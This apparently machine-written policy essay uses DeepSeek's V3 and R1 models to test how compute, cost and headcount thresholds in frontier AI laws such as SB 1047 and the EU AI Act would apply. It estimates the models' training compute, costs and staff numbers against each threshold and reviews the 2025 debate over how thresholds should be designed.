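# DeepSeek as a test case for size-based exemptions from frontier AI rules

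## Why frontier AI rules exempt smaller developers, and the measures used up to 2024

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. In December 2024 and January 2025 it released two models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American systems of the day. It had a few hundred staff and reported a final training cost of under $6 million for V3. Both models were open-weight, meaning anyone could download, run and modify their trained parameters. Since then the company has been the standard counterexample to size-based exemptions in AI safety law, which free a developer from some or all duties if its revenue, staff or spending is below a set figure. The argument is that if a small company can build a model near the frontier, a law that covers only large companies will miss some of the models its drafters were worried about. Whether the argument works depends on which quantity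 a given law measures and whether DeepSeek was above or below the threshold.

Frontier AI laws address catastrophic risks from the most capable general-purpose models, such as help with making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that never became law, is a good example of what they require. According to a summary of the June version by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol before training began, setting out the tests it would run and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. It would also have had to send the regulator a copy, assess the finished model before release, certify its compliance every year, and report any safety incident within 72 hours of learning about it. From 2028 it would have needed a certificate from an outside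 auditor as well. The written safety plan (usually called a safety framework), the report and the incident notice also appear in two state laws of 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

### The case for sparing small firms

A protocol and an audit are minor expenses for a company that spends $100 million on a training run, but they may not be for a startup. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies and opposed SB 1047, argued that large software companies have "armies of lawyers" while startups would have to pay outside counsel. The firm had an obvious interest in making this argument, but a compliance cost that is roughly the same for everyone does take a bigger share of a small budget, which helps incumbents. It is harder to say how much this matters. The Assembly committee called the bill's requirements "not onerous",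 partly because they resembled procedures that developers already claimed to follow. That reasoning was more convincing for the big labs, which had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, than for a newcomer starting from nothing.

Regulators also have small budgets. The committee wanted the state to be able to raise SB 1047's threshold over time, if only "to avoid overwhelming" the new office in charge, because a model that was exceptional in 2024 might be ordinary and harmless five years later. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, similarly argue that governments have little technical expertise in this area and that every harmless developer they regulate draws attention away from the dangerous ones.

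All of these reasons concern the burden of regulation, and they would hold even if small developers were exactly as dangerous as large ones. To justify an exemption, a legislator also has to believe that exempting small developers leaves little risk unregulated. Scott Wiener, the San Francisco state senator who introduced SB 1047, made a similar argument in Wiener (2024), *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, addressed to a member of Congress who had criticised the bill. He wrote that the focus on the largest models was intentional because they had "the greatest potential for both benefit and harm". This argument is about large models, and extending it to large companies requires a further assumption. DeepSeek challenges the premise that exempt firms pose little risk more than it challenges the other reasons for an exemption.

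### Four families of threshold

Most laws decide who is covered by using a threshold, a rule that compares a measured quantity with a fixed value. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), from a group that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, convened in September 2024, has the fullest discussion of thresholds for AI. It sorts the options into four families and pairs each with a rule from another field.

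| Family | Example for AI | Comparable rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | US workplace-safety rules partly exempt firms with at most 10 employees from keeping injury logs |
| Cost | Computing power used in training | US clean-air rules require permits for plants emitting 100 or 250 tons of pollutants a year |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million |
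| Impact | Number of commercial users | The EU puts extra duties on online platforms with 45 million monthly users there |

By default, they advise choosing a measure that fits the law's aim, such as headcount or revenue for encouraging startups, or test results for stopping misuse of dangerous capabilities. This is sensible but awkward to apply to a catastrophic-risk law with a size exemption, because such a law has both aims and they call for different measures.

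Bommasani and colleagues stress three practical considerations that narrow the choice of measure. The first is when the quantity can be known. A developer can estimate its computing needs while budgeting, but test results exist only once the model does, and user numbers only after release. Requiring a safety plan before training makes little sense if the company learns a year later that the law applied to it. The second is how well people agree on the measurement. Revenue has a long-settled accounting definition, but there is no standard test for whether a model could help to build a weapon. The third is whether outsiders can check the answer. They can rerun a capability test, but they may need to monitor the data centre to verify training compute, and they may be unable to see the size of a training dataset. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York under which companies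 decided for themselves whether they were in scope, and a great many decided that they were not.

Developer-level measures do well on all three counts. A company knows last year's revenue and this year's payroll before it trains anything, and auditors can confirm both. But regulators can infer little about the model from either figure, which is why the California group advised against generic thresholds of this kind, with DeepSeek as its example.

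Europe's usual headcount test is the European Commission's 2003 definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. A firm qualifies if it has fewer than 250 staff and either annual turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet total of no more than €43 million. The staff and finances of linked companies also count, so a large group cannot qualify by setting up a small subsidiary. A firm changes category only after two consecutive years above or below the thresholds. The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the definition to lighten some paperwork for small providers, but it does not exempt them from the duties on the most capable models.

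### Counting operations and counting dollars

Before 2025 legislators mostly relied on the cost family, and above all on training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, in floating-point operations or FLOP. This is a total and not a speed, although legal commentary often adds "per second" by mistake. For language models there is a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

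Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

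The word "active" matters because many recent models, including DeepSeek's, send each token through only part of the network. A model with 400 billion parameters that uses 40 billion of them per token takes about a tenth as much compute to train as an ordinary 400-billion-parameter model trained on the same text. A model's advertised size is therefore a poor guide to whether it crosses a compute threshold.

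Frontier AI rules measure training compute mainly because of scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance improves predictably with the compute, data and parameters that go into it. Compute is a proxy for capability, and capability is a proxy for danger, but developers can get more capability from less training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe several ways to do this in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. One is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. They recommend that regulators allow for a reduction in training compute of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses an existing model in this way. On that figure, a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations could match one that would otherwise have needed 1.5 × 10^26. They also estimate that running a finished model with 100 to 1,000 times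 the usual compute per question can make up for about a hundredfold less training compute.

The formula also doesn't specify what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to count the compute used to generate artificial training data, and whether a run that crashes and restarts from a saved copy should count twice. When compute thresholds first appeared, the standard view was that the initial pass through the text used about 99 percent of the training budget. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that later stages of training used 10 to 20 percent, and many expected that share to grow. These questions can be answered, but two states could answer them differently and therefore cover different models.

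The same problem arises with money and has caused more confusion there. The final-run cost is the price of the computing time for the training run that produced the released model. The full development cost covers all spending on the model, including experiments, failed runs, data, staff and hardware. Both are legitimate figures, but comparing one company's final-run cost with another's full development cost is of very little use. Legislators who write "cost" into a law have to specify which of the two they mean.

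### Three thresholds and what became of them

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first measure to set a threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers of models above it had to report to the federal government, including on the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The threshold was to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, no known model had crossed 10^26 by the end of 2024. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

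The EU set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than that is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, track serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Around 20 models appeared to be over the threshold at the end of 2024. The European Commission can change the threshold and can designate models below it as posing systemic risk. The EU's is the only one of the three thresholds that survived as law, and the duties attached to it began to apply in August 2025.

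Neither the order nor the Act exempted small developers whose models were above the computing threshold. A company with twelve employees that trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations would have had the same duties as Google. Small firms avoided these duties only because few could afford that much computing.

SB 1047 began in much the same way. The May 2024 version used an alternative test, which covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations or with enough compute that it could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. By early June, a requirement that the compute cost more than $100 million had replaced the second condition. This made the test cumulative, meaning that a model had to meet both conditions to be covered. The California Report describes the bill by its cost threshold alone, but the compute threshold also applied.

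Wiener announced the extra condition at a town hall event, which the AI newsletter Transformer covered under the headline *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. He gave the same reason in July in an open letter to two of the bill's main opponents in Silicon Valley, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). The letter listed the $100 million requirement among the amendments he had made to avoid "unintentionally sweeping in startups". Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the same worry in more technical terms. Computing gets cheaper every year, so more and more developers can afford any fixed number of operations, and a rule meant for the frontier would end up covering companies far behind it.

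The cost condition solved that problem but created the opposite one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the original bill, pointed out in his blog post *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that a dollar threshold allows more computing as prices fall. He cited a rough estimate that 10^26 operations already cost about $70 million. At that price, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so a model trained with 1.3 × 10^26 would have exceeded the compute threshold but not been covered. If prices halved, the effective threshold would double to about 2.9 × 10^26. Inflation adjustments to the dollar figure would raise it further, and better algorithms would make the models just below it more capable. The regulator could not have fixed this, because from 2027 it could change the compute threshold but not the cost threshold, and lowering the compute threshold would not have covered any more models once cost was the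 tighter condition.

Mowshowitz expected little practical harm in the near term, since the biggest models would soon use far more compute than $100 million could buy. That was reasonable for the biggest models, but it doesn't account for a cheap model that performs nearly as well. The deleted performance condition was the only part of SB 1047 that might have covered such a model. Even its coverage is uncertain, because the condition used a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 as its benchmark, and no known model of that size existed.

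Andreessen Horowitz objected from the other side that the $100 million threshold would not protect startups, because several in its own portfolio had raised more than that to pay for training. But the bill counted only the market price of the computing time used to train a particular model, and a startup can raise $100 million without spending nearly that much on one run. The firm also counted at least three existing models above the bill's separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied only to people who fine-tuned (trained further) a model the bill already covered, and no covered models existed yet. Its complaint that the bill set no cost condition for fine-tuning was sounder, and the final version added one of $10 million.

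The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. His complaint was nearly the opposite of the startups'. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so.

Within four months DeepSeek had given opponents of such thresholds a much better example than Newsom had, although its models were neither specialised nor, in total parameters, small. DeepSeek shows that a small developer can matter, but a single case doesn't show how often small developers do. Finding that out would require counting the developers below a given threshold and checking how many had built anything close to the best models. DeepSeek became famous because it was unusual. Wiener claimed only that the largest models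 had the most potential for harm, which a single exception does not overturn. How much the exception should worry a legislator depends on what an uncovered model could do. Missing one such developer among several hundred exempt firms might be acceptable, given the compliance costs saved, if the damage is limited, but it would be terrible if the damage included mass casualties.

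## How small DeepSeek was in January 2025: staff, spending and computing power

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used machine learning to trade. High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and spun off DeepSeek in May 2023 to work on AI outside finance. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that High-Flyer paid for the new company itself because outside investors saw no business model in it. Gregory Allen, who testified about DeepSeek to the US House science committee, saw the fund's influence in the techniques DeepSeek used in its models to get more work out of its hardware.

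DeepSeek had no venture capital, but it wasn't short of money. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that "money has never been the problem for us". He said the problem was the ban on chip shipments. This makes DeepSeek an odd example of a small firm. The startups that SB 1047's opponents wanted to protect depended on what investors would give them, whereas DeepSeek had a backer that could buy chips by the thousand.

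Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek at about 150 employees and growing rapidly, without explaining where the number comes from. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the R1 paper that Guo, Yang and colleagues published in Nature in September 2025, lists 194 authors. That is only a rough guide to staff numbers, because an author list can include interns and people who have since left (some had moved to universities, a trading firm and a secondary school) and can omit employees who did not work on the model. The two numbers are close enough to make 150 to 200 a reasonable guess for January 2025. However, High-Flyer and DeepSeek often shared staff, so even an exact payroll would not show how many people worked on the models.

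DeepSeek's revenue is harder to estimate. As a private company with no outside investors, it had little reason to publish the figure and did not. Its prices suggest that revenue was small. DeepSeek charged about $2.20 per million tokens of R1's output, when OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model, o1. *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, by the research institute Epoch AI, attributes most of that gap to DeepSeek's very low gross margin. At that price, DeepSeek would have needed to sell about 23 trillion tokens of output to take in $50 million, which is more text than it used to train V3. But this is an inference from prices, and DeepSeek's popularity was rising very fast by the end of January.

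### What the $5.6 million paid for

The number that made DeepSeek famous comes from its technical report on V3, and anyone can rebuild it. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, made to comply with American export rules. Each trillion tokens of text took this cluster 3.7 days, and the training data came to 14.8 trillion tokens. A GPU hour is one chip running for one hour, so:

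2,048 chips × 24 hours × 3.7 days ≈ 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens

180,000 × 14.8 ≈ 2.664 million GPU hours

Later stages, which taught the model to handle longer documents and follow instructions, took another 124,000 GPU hours. This brought the total to 2.788 million GPU hours, or $5.576 million at $2 an hour.

The $2 is an assumed rental price, but DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centres and paid no such rent for them. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study of three other AI companies, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed $1.50 to $3.00 for similar chips. At those prices, V3 would have cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

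DeepSeek stated in the technical report that the figure covered only the official training of V3, and excluded earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Other people often repeated the number without this qualification.

Epoch AI found implausible some people's suspicion that the reported cost was false, and thought the cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design. It calculated that DeepSeek's chips did useful work at only about 23 percent of their theoretical speed. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately checks the figures with general scaling formulas, which predict about 2.5 million GPU hours, compared with the 2.8 million reported. The predicted cost was only $2.9 million because the calculation used a lower price for computing.

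Neither check is fully independent, since both rely on DeepSeek's description of how it trained the model. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei pointed out that outsiders can verify the size of an open-weight model but not the number of tokens its developer trained it on. Amodei runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, but he still accepted the $6 million figure. Whether he was right to do so hardly matters for a $100 million threshold. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens as it reported, the run would have cost about $11 million. To reach $100 million, it would have needed roughly 265 trillion tokens, or 18 times what it reported.

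### The $294,000 for R1

In September 2025 DeepSeek disclosed a second, even smaller figure with the Nature paper, saying that R1 had cost $294,000 to train. The version of the paper it posted in January had not included this figure. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* compared it with a 2023 statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training foundation models cost "much more" than $100 million.

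The two figures describe different things. R1 is V3 with further training, and the $294,000 covers only the further training. The developers started from the base version of V3 and used reinforcement learning: the model attempted problems in mathematics, coding and science, and training strengthened whatever had led to correct answers. This produced a model called R1-Zero, which reasoned well but was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To fix that, they went back to the V3 base, trained it on a small set of readable examples, and then put it through more reinforcement learning and general training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the updated preprint, gives the hours for each part:

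| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Building R1 from nothing would have required building V3 first. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted that the $294,000 for R1 came on top of about $6 million for the base model. The unrounded figures add up to $5.87 million. This total covers only the final training runs and leaves out, among other things, the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with A100 chips.

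In January, Epoch AI had estimated that this stage cost about $1 million, more than three times the actual figure. Its biggest uncertainty was how many answers the model generated at each training step. It had guessed 65,536, but the number was 512. An error that large in the workload would normally produce a much larger error in the cost estimate. The chips probably ran far less efficiently during reinforcement learning than Epoch AI had assumed. If so, the cost per operation can vary even within one company.

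### Chips, experiments and salaries

The argument that DeepSeek was not cheap is based mostly on its hardware. Patel and colleagues believed it had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They estimated the company's spending on chips at over $500 million, its total investment in servers at about $1.6 billion, and the cost of operating them at another $944 million. If their chip count is right, V3's training run used about 4 percent of the chips.

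These numbers call for caution because SemiAnalysis sells the detailed model behind them and outsiders can't easily check the work. Published versions of the server total also differ. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates*, a summary of the same article, gives about $1.3 billion. A bigger difficulty is deciding how much of the hardware cost to attribute to V3. High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the chips and used them for trading, serving customers and research, and chips last for several models.

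Amodei's essay, which is sometimes treated as a second estimate, adds a price to SemiAnalysis's estimate but does not confirm it. Amodei took the count of 50,000 Hopper chips from SemiAnalysis's reporting and said he could not be certain it was true. He put the chips' cost at around $1 billion and concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American AI labs. He was also arguing for stricter export controls, a case that was easier to make if DeepSeek had needed a lot of American chips.

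At his price of $1 billion for 50,000 chips, each chip costs about $20,000, so the 2,048 that trained V3 would have cost around $41 million to buy. That is about seven times the imputed rent for the same cluster, though the $20,000 is only a rough average over chips of different quality.

DeepSeek's spending on research computing can also be estimated from the cost of its final training runs. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up 9.6 percent of research computing expenditure at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that disclosed their computing costs when they went public in January 2026. If DeepSeek's share fell in the same range, the $5.87 million for V3 and R1 implies between $26 million and $61 million of research computing.

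DeepSeek was not in that study, and estimates for three companies with wide error bars are weak evidence about a fourth. It is also unclear which end of the range fits DeepSeek better. A company behind the frontier can copy what has already worked and skip some experiments, but DeepSeek also developed new methods. Patel and colleagues report that one of its main innovations, which reduces the memory a model needs while running, took a team several months.

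The range also excludes salaries. If 150 employees cost an average of $260,000 each for a year, the upper estimate would rise from $61 million to $100 million. That average is conceivable, since DeepSeek allegedly offered some candidates over $1.3 million, but it is probably too high for the whole staff, and not everyone worked on these two models. If the hardware is counted as rent, a full development cost in the high tens of millions of dollars seems most likely. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates for V3 ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, and much of that spread could come from how people account for the chips.

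DeepSeek's achievement was still real. V3's final training run was several times cheaper, though not hundreds of times cheaper, than that of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Amodei wrote had cost "a few $10M's" to train. He argued that this saving was roughly what anyone should have expected. By his guess, the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, and Anthropic had trained Sonnet, which he considered the better model, 9 to 12 months before he wrote the essay. If V3 was on trend, other developers would soon be able to do the same, which is a bigger problem for a fixed threshold than a single exceptional result would be.

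### V3's training compute

The estimate for training compute uses the formula of six operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Epoch AI does the same calculation and rounds the answer to 3 × 10^24. The scaling formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* give 2.9 × 10^24. These estimates agree well, although they share most of their inputs. The simple formula leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to each other, so the true total is probably a little higher.

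The estimate of training compute would have to be three times higher to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, which is very unlikely given the GPU hours. Epoch AI puts the H800's peak speed at about 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second, so 2.788 million GPU hours could yield at most 1.5 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek would have had to run its chips at two-thirds of peak speed for the whole project to pass 10^25. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent of peak for this kind of training.

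The same method gives R1 an upper limit of about 8 × 10^23 operations, the most that its additional 147,000 GPU hours could have produced at peak speed. The actual number was probably far lower. If the estimate for V3 is right, V3 and R1 together used at most 4.1 × 10^24 operations.

V3 fell below the EU threshold mainly because it activates only a small part of its network for each token. An ordinary model with the same 671 billion parameters, trained on the same text, would have taken 6 × 10^25 operations to train, well over the threshold. A regulator who mistakenly used V3's advertised parameter count would get the same figure and conclude that V3 was covered.

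Other developers needed much more computing power for similar results. Meta used 30.84 million GPU hours for Llama 3.1 405B, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, and on better chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* rates V3 as equal or superior to the Llama model. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the original GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25. *Compute-intensive models*, a database of training estimates, gives rough figures for two Chinese models, 2.5 × 10^25 for ByteDance's and 3.6 × 10^25 for Zhipu AI's (now Z.ai). On those figures, the EU threshold would have covered two of DeepSeek's domestic competitors but not DeepSeek.

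DeepSeek may also have benefited from computing that other companies paid for. Patel and colleagues think part of its training data came from OpenAI's models, which would be a form of distillation. Amodei took no position on this. If it happened, V3's total does not include the operations OpenAI used for its own models, and the thresholds of 2023 and 2024 would not have added them.

### How R1 compared with o1

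DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely known model trained to reason at length before answering. The two models scored very close to each other on most of the tests for which DeepSeek published both results. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, and o1 scored 79.2. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, R1 scored 49.2 percent and o1 scored 48.9. o1 was ahead on graduate-level science questions (75.7 against 71.5) and well ahead on recalling obscure facts (47.0 against 30.1).

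Epoch AI counted 11 such comparisons and found o1 ahead in six. Two of those six report the same programming-contest results, once as a rating and once as a percentile, so each model leads in five distinct comparisons. DeepSeek took o1's numbers from OpenAI's publications because it had trouble accessing the model from China. It also chose the tests, which led Epoch AI to suspect that o1 was still somewhat better overall. Patel and colleagues accused DeepSeek of leaving out the benchmarks where R1 did not lead, but that is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's table, in which R1 loses about half of the comparisons.

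User votes were consistent with the test results. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. On January 24, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in the site's ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

This puts R1 close to the best models the public could use, but behind o3, a considerably stronger successor to o1 for which OpenAI had already shown results. Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs in the efficiency of its methods, and Amodei described V3 as close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. A law could reasonably have ignored R1 if it was meant to cover only the single most capable model in the world, but not if it was meant to cover models about as capable as o1.

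### V3 and R1 against the thresholds of 2023 and 2024

The table applies the main thresholds to V3 and R1. The R1 column includes the cost and computing power used for V3, since R1 could not exist without it. The development cost estimates scale up the cost of the final training run using the ratios from Denain and Wu.

| Threshold | V3 | R1, including V3 | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
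| 10^25 operations (EU AI Act) | 3.3 × 10^24 | At most 4.1 × 10^24 | No |
| 10^26 operations (Executive Order 14110, SB 1047) | 3.3 × 10^24 | At most 4.1 × 10^24 | No |
| $100 million, final-run cost (SB 1047) | $5.6 million | $5.9 million | No |
| $100 million, full development cost (in no law) | $25–58 million in computing, plus staff; over $500 million if all chip purchases count | $26–61 million in computing, plus staff; over $500 million if all chip purchases count | Depends on the accounting |
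| 250 staff (EU definition of a small or medium-sized firm) | About 150–200 at DeepSeek alone | The same | Probably not, unless High-Flyer's staff count |

None of these rules bound anyone when R1 came out. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, the EU's duties did not begin until August, and Trump rescinded the executive order the day R1 was released. In the first three rows of the table, the test that would have excluded DeepSeek's models does not depend on the size of the company. If Google had trained V3 in the same way, the model would have been below the same thresholds by the same margins. DeepSeek's small staff and low revenue made it a memorable example, but its models fell below these thresholds because they were trained efficiently.

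V3's training compute was about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. A successor trained on three times as much text, or with three times as many active parameters, would have reached the EU threshold. SB 1047 would have covered only models that met both of its conditions. V3 met neither, so it would still have been excluded if either condition had been dropped.

The headcount row matters least for safety, because the AI Act offers small firms only lighter paperwork. DeepSeek also may not have qualified. Its own staff was probably under 250, and turnover of less than €50 million would have met the financial condition even with a large stock of chips on its balance sheet. But if High-Flyer counted as a linked company, its employees and income would be added to the totals. Ownership raises a similar problem for the revenue tests in the 2025 state laws.

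Whether the full development cost reached $100 million depends on which expenses count, and no law had settled that. Including computing for experiments probably does not bring the total to $100 million, but adding a year's salaries might. Adding chip purchases would easily do so if the SemiAnalysis estimate of $500 million is right, since attributing a fifth of that to these models is enough. SB 1047 avoided this question by counting only the market price of the computing used in training. That figure is relatively easy to verify, and it put DeepSeek at about 6 percent of the threshold.

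## How the case was argued in the first half of 2025

DeepSeek released R1 while California was still deciding what to do after the veto of SB 1047. The expert group Newsom had convened published a draft report on March 18, 2025, eight weeks after R1 came out. According to MultiState's *California's Blueprint for Responsible AI Governance* (2025), Wiener was considering which of the draft's recommendations to put into a new bill, SB 53, so the group's views on thresholds had a fair chance of becoming law. Over the next few months, lawyers, investors and policy researchers proposed competing approaches to thresholds, each of which would treat a company like DeepSeek differently.

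### DeepSeek as an argument against measuring the company

Bommasani and colleagues used DeepSeek to argue against thresholds based on the developer. They wrote that many small organisations can build "hugely influential and potentially risky" models, as DeepSeek had shown, so a rule that measures the company "may inadvertently ignore key players". Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might also look small by a conventional measure such as headcount. They also worried that a test based on the whole company can cover a huge firm from another industry that is only trying out AI, because it doesn't separate the firm's AI work from its other business.

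DeepSeek's example does not justify the word "many", since it was a single company with access to a hedge fund's chips. The American labs are weaker examples, because companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model are small only in staff. This is a good reason not to base exemptions on headcount, but it has little bearing on exemptions based on money.

The group's caution was also fairly narrow, applying to "customary" measures that don't reflect how the AI industry works. The same report accepted headcount or revenue exemptions meant to help startups. Like headcount and revenue, a company's yearly spending on AI research describes the developer, but it is specific to AI, so the caution as worded doesn't rule it out.

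Bommasani and colleagues also had doubts about training compute and concluded that no law should use it alone. Besides the problems with better algorithms and distillation, they noted that compute doesn't indicate how widely people will use a model. They thought compute worked best as an easy first filter to pick out developers who might deserve a closer look.

They pointed to the EU's AI Act as a more flexible design. When deciding whether to designate a model below the compute threshold, the regulator can consider benchmark results, energy use, or whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to a risky model below the threshold. In principle, this gives the EU a way to cover a model like R1. The user count would help little, though, because people who download an open-weight model and run it themselves don't register with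 anyone. The group noted that developers of open models may not know how people use their models.

Most changes to the threshold chapter between the draft and the final version of June 17 concerned compute. The group received more than 60 submissions on the whole draft. Some respondents called compute thresholds useful and necessary, others wanted the group to reject them more firmly, and everyone who commented on them accepted that they had significant flaws. In the final version, the group strengthened its criticism of relying on compute alone and emphasized updating thresholds more. It also added material on distillation, algorithmic efficiency and models derived from other models, all of which bear on DeepSeek.

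Its list of changes does not mention developer-level thresholds. The draft already ranked them below compute, as shown by an April submission that endorsed the ranking. The summary principle that thresholds are "often imperfect but necessary tools" is also unchanged from the draft, which MultiState quoted in March. So the group became more sceptical of compute over those three months but apparently kept its view of developer-level measures.

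The best reply to the group's use of DeepSeek is that the example counts just as much against compute thresholds. V3 was well below the EU's threshold, so a law that relied on it could have missed the model even without a size exemption. Van der Geest (2025), of the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19, made this argument in May in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*. She took R1 as evidence that regulators cannot infer what a model can do from the amount of compute used to train it. She also expected developers to design models to stay below a compute threshold.

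One of her proposals was to compare each new model with the best performers at the time, which would have ranked R1 near the top. Her main example of harm fits this debate less well. The Dutch tax agency used a simple profiling algorithm to look for benefits fraud and wrongly accused large numbers of families. The case shows that a small system can ruin lives, but the drafters of catastrophic-risk laws were trying to prevent a different kind of harm, and a threshold that caught the Dutch algorithm would not help them do that.

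### Compute as a filter, with exemptions behind it

The April submission, *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), came from two staff members of the Institute for Law & AI writing in their own names. They agreed with the California group that compute, combined with other measures, was better than a test based on the developer. They argued that training compute still tracks capability, although models can now improve their answers by "thinking" for longer, because when two models get the same computing per question, the one with more training compute tends to do better. Training compute is also hard to disguise, and since models often differ in it by a factor of ten or more, most developers will know whether a rule applies to them.

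Compute is still not a good measure of danger, and they didn't claim it was. They wanted to pair it with capability tests, which measure the risk more directly. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had taken a similar view in *Training Compute Thresholds*, arguing that compute should be used to identify models for further scrutiny, but should not by itself determine what their developers have to do.

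Arnold and Bernardo put most weight on updating the threshold. They expected any fixed threshold to become too broad, to miss capable models, or to do both at once, which they called "a truly unfortunate, but entirely plausible, result". *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) suggests how quickly a threshold can become too broad. Its median forecast was that by the end of 2028, 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations, compared with around 20 at the end of 2024, and 81 would exceed 10^26. DeepSeek is an example of the other failure, a capable model below the threshold. Raising the threshold to deal with the first problem makes the second one worse, so a regulator who can only change that number cannot fix both.

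They recommended naming a competent agency to make the updates, with regular reviews and a purpose clause to limit how far the agency could go. Such a clause might confine the law to models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase a specified risk. They complained that the final SB 1047 had no updating mechanism apart from an inflation adjustment. This is true of the bill's cost threshold but a little unfair to its compute threshold, which the regulator could have changed.

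It may seem odd that the same comments accept exemptions for small businesses. The explanation is partly political. Debates about scope tend to get stuck on whether a threshold is too hard on one kind of developer, and raising it for everyone is a clumsy way to help that group. Arnold and Bernardo preferred to help the group directly, and suggested several ways to do it:

- a carve-out, which excludes a group such as small businesses or open-source developers entirely;
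- a lighter tier, under which a small firm might have to file reports but not run the same tests as a large one;
- an exemption process, through which a developer could get a model released from its duties if, say, months of use had not added to the risk in question.

*LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) describes a compute threshold paired with capability tests and exemptions. The threshold would select the models, the tests would show which of them needed the heavier duties, and the exemptions would then adjust the burden for particular developers.

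DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were below the usual compute thresholds, so they would have gone untested under a law that required capability tests only for models above those thresholds. Capability tests help in a case like this only if the law covers any model that exceeds either the compute threshold or the capability threshold. The comments call the two measures complementary but don't specify whether a model would have to exceed both thresholds or only one.

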